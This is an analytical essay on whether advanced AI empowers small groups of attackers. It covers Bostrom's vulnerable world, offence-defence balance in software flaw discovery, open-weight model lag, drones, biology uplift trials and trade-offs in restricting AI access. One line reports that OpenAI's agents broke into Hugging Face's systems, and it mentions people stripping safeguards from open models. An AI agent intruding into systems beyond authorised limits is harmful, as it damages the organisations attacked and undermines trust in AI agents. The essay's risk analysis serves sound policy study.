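Reducing the number of willing attackers helps less than one might expect. Suppose the number needed to devastate civilisation is somewhere between one and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. Devastation is then certain with 10,000 willing attackers, and halving their number lowers the probability only to about 92 per cent.

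Bostrom therefore considers extremely effective preventive policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages, because he thinks they are well known. But such a system could give a dictator the control that makes concentrated power dangerous.

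He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to attacks of this kind and warns against relying too much on governance.

The history of terrorism supports the fourth premise better than the first. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried for years to make biological weapons, but it is not known to have killed anyone with them. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Some people want to kill on a huge scale but so far have mostly lacked the skill, which advanced AI might supply.

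### Wittes and Blum on many-to-many threats

Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's *The Future of Violence* (2015) starts from three premises about networked computers, biotechnology and robotics, which are already spreading. First, these technologies give individuals a capacity to attack that once belonged to states. Second, everyone becomes more vulnerable because distance and borders offer less protection. Third, defence also spreads, because private companies and ordinary people control many of the systems that need protecting.

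In an earlier essay, *Hoover Task Force Short Essay #2*, Wittes (2013) explained what such technologies have in common: people develop them openly for civilian purposes, the knowledge and materials are widely available, newcomers can start cheaply, and victims find it hard to trace an attack.

If the premises hold, governments may no longer be able to provide the protection for which people give up some liberty in Hobbes's bargain. Wittes and Blum still expect the state to remain the main provider of security. According to American University's *Book Review*, they recommend more government surveillance, compulsory safety features in dangerous products and legal liability for insecure software. In Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People*, Blum accepts limited surveillance if it protects her from "lots of Little Brothers" who are less accountable than a democratic government.

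The first premise fits computer crime better than physical violence. Hackers attack strangers on other continents, but few people have killed anyone that way. Giving everyone better tools also doesn't necessarily favour attackers, because the same technologies can strengthen governments, as a review of *The Future of Violence* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* notes.

### How growth changes the balance between attack and defence

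The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that it can change because both sides invest more, even if neither gains on the other.

Their clearest example is the search for flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If the software has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender D, the number known only to the attacker is on average

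A × (N − D)/N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, more searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. AI that makes both sides better at searching could therefore make software less safe for some years and then much safer.

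In the model, a flaw is fixed as soon as it is found, but a hospital, for example, may take months to update its computers. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. On the other hand, if both sides use similar AI, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

In other kinds of conflict, defenders may never gain the later advantage. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, which fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile. On average, 2.5 missiles get through. If both sides double their missiles and interceptors, the average rises to 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might eventually favour the defender, who could fill the air around a target with drones, but they consider this far from certain.

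States can also be better off when attackers have a large advantage than when they have a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and wars are large. A greater advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less damaging. The model covers only two states, so it gives little reason to expect the same result with thousands of individuals.

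### How fast AI and drones are spreading

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models and try to remove their safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

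Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber attack and defence. It found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind. Earlier open models were six to ten months behind. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February 2026 on short tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, using a newer model and different tests. The two estimates overlap, so they do not show whether the gap is closing.

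*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate how far open models lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But even a year's lag would give defenders little time to replace old equipment.

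Drones have already spread to armed groups. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State attacked Iraqi forces with modified commercial drones. Hamas used small drones against Israeli observation posts in October 2023. In July 2024 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen and receive Iranian weapons, killed a man in Tel Aviv with a long-range drone. In August 2025 an armed group in Colombia attacked a police helicopter with a drone, and at least twelve officers died.

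These groups could reach targets they previously could not. But they have many members, and some have territory or a foreign sponsor. People also planned the attacks and usually steered the drones. The cases show that cheap weapons spread quickly, but they don't show that one person with an AI model can command a private army.

### Whether AI helps unskilled attackers

The best experiment on unskilled users concerns biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

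That difference comes to four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from about a quarter less likely to more than 2.5 times as likely. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about models released a year later, and no comparable trial of those models appears to have been published.

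For 2026 models, most of the evidence comes from developers. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability and restricted access to the model's full abilities.

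Anthropic's warning is about attackers who already have money and staff, so it doesn't contradict the trial. Developers also have mixed motives when they issue such warnings, since calling a model dangerous makes it sound impressive but may attract regulation.

### Separate attacks or a chain

Bostrom's scenario would be catastrophic even if violence did not compound. If 8,000 people each attacked a city for their own reasons, the total damage would depend on the number of attackers, and no attack would need to cause another.

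One attack could inspire others. Bostrom notes that after the first, everybody would know that such an attack was possible. Towers and colleagues (2015) studied mass killings with firearms in the United States and estimated that each led to at least 0.3 more within about two weeks. A reproduction number of 0.3 is well below 1, so the chain would die out, with an average of about 1.4 killings in total, including the first. A later analysis by Lankford and Tomek (2018) found no such short-term effect. Imitation also depends on people willing to copy the attack, and a mass killer can seldom strike twice.

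Retaliation by states could do far more harm than the attacks that provoke it. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. The wars that the United States then fought in Afghanistan and Iraq killed hundreds of thousands, although Iraq had no part in the attacks. If AI makes attacks harder to trace, a government may have nobody to punish, or it may punish the wrong country. A small group with few weapons could therefore cause a large war.

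A collapse of order is the most likely way for separate attacks to become a growing chain. Suppose each successful attack inspires two attempts and the police stop 80 per cent of them. The reproduction number is then 0.4, and the chain dies out. If the attacks damage the police so badly that they stop only 40 per cent, the number rises to 1.2 and violence grows. In the more pessimistic version of Bostrom's scenario about easy nuclear weapons, societies split into factions that fight until nobody can build another bomb.

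So far, terrorist attacks on stable states have more often made similar attacks harder than easier. After 2001, for example, many governments expanded their intelligence services and airport security. Even in Baghdad during Iraq's civil war, each chain of attacks tended to die out. But attackers there had ordinary weapons. A country would find it much harder to recover from a single attack that disabled its government.

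### Restricting and sharing access

Restricting access to dangerous AI makes attacks by small groups less likely but leaves more power with those who still have access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recognises both problems, warning about new weapons and recommending that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to frontier AI.

Going from one holder to a few is an easier trade-off than going from a few to everyone. Suppose each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of using the capability for mass murder, and a 10 per cent chance of joining an attempt to seize power that succeeds only if every holder joins. If the holders act independently, the risks change with the number of holders as follows.

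| Number of holders | Chance that at least one commits mass murder | Chance that all join a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost none |

On these invented numbers, having three holders removes nearly all the danger of a seizure and adds little danger of mass murder. But a president who controls all three could make them act as one. If the three are rival states, they may also go to war with one another.

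Most proposals lie between complete secrecy and open release.

| Approach | Danger it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access for several trusted bodies | Seizure of power by one holder, with less risk of misuse than open release | Someone has to choose the bodies, and they may not be independent |
| Earlier access for defenders | Attacks soon after release | Defenders may not fix their systems in time |
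| Control of specific tools | Attacks that need those tools | It fails if the materials are already everywhere |
| Open release | Concentration of power | Nobody can take the model back from an attacker |

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders earlier access. In the software example, if both sides find 50 flaws, the attacker is left with 25 that the defender missed. If the defender uses a head start to find 80, the attacker is left with 10. The head start lasts only until attackers get a similar model, which AISI estimates could take four to seven months. Anthropic also decided which companies deserved protection first, and the others had to wait.

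Giving several trusted bodies access could reduce that dependence if a legislature or court, rather than a company, set the rules for choosing them. Universities and independent auditors would be good choices because they have less to gain from a seizure of power. But each extra body would give spies or criminals another place to steal the model from.

Controlling specific tools would still allow ordinary uses of AI. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so the public would not need its own machines. He also wants governments and researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. They would need to know in advance which technologies are which, and software that finds flaws can be both protective and dangerous.

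Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. A new voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of some closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet.

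A government can reverse a restriction more easily than a release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. This is a reason for caution with the first release of a dangerous capability. It is a weaker reason to make the restriction permanent, especially if the officials who decide when to lift it are among the few people with access.
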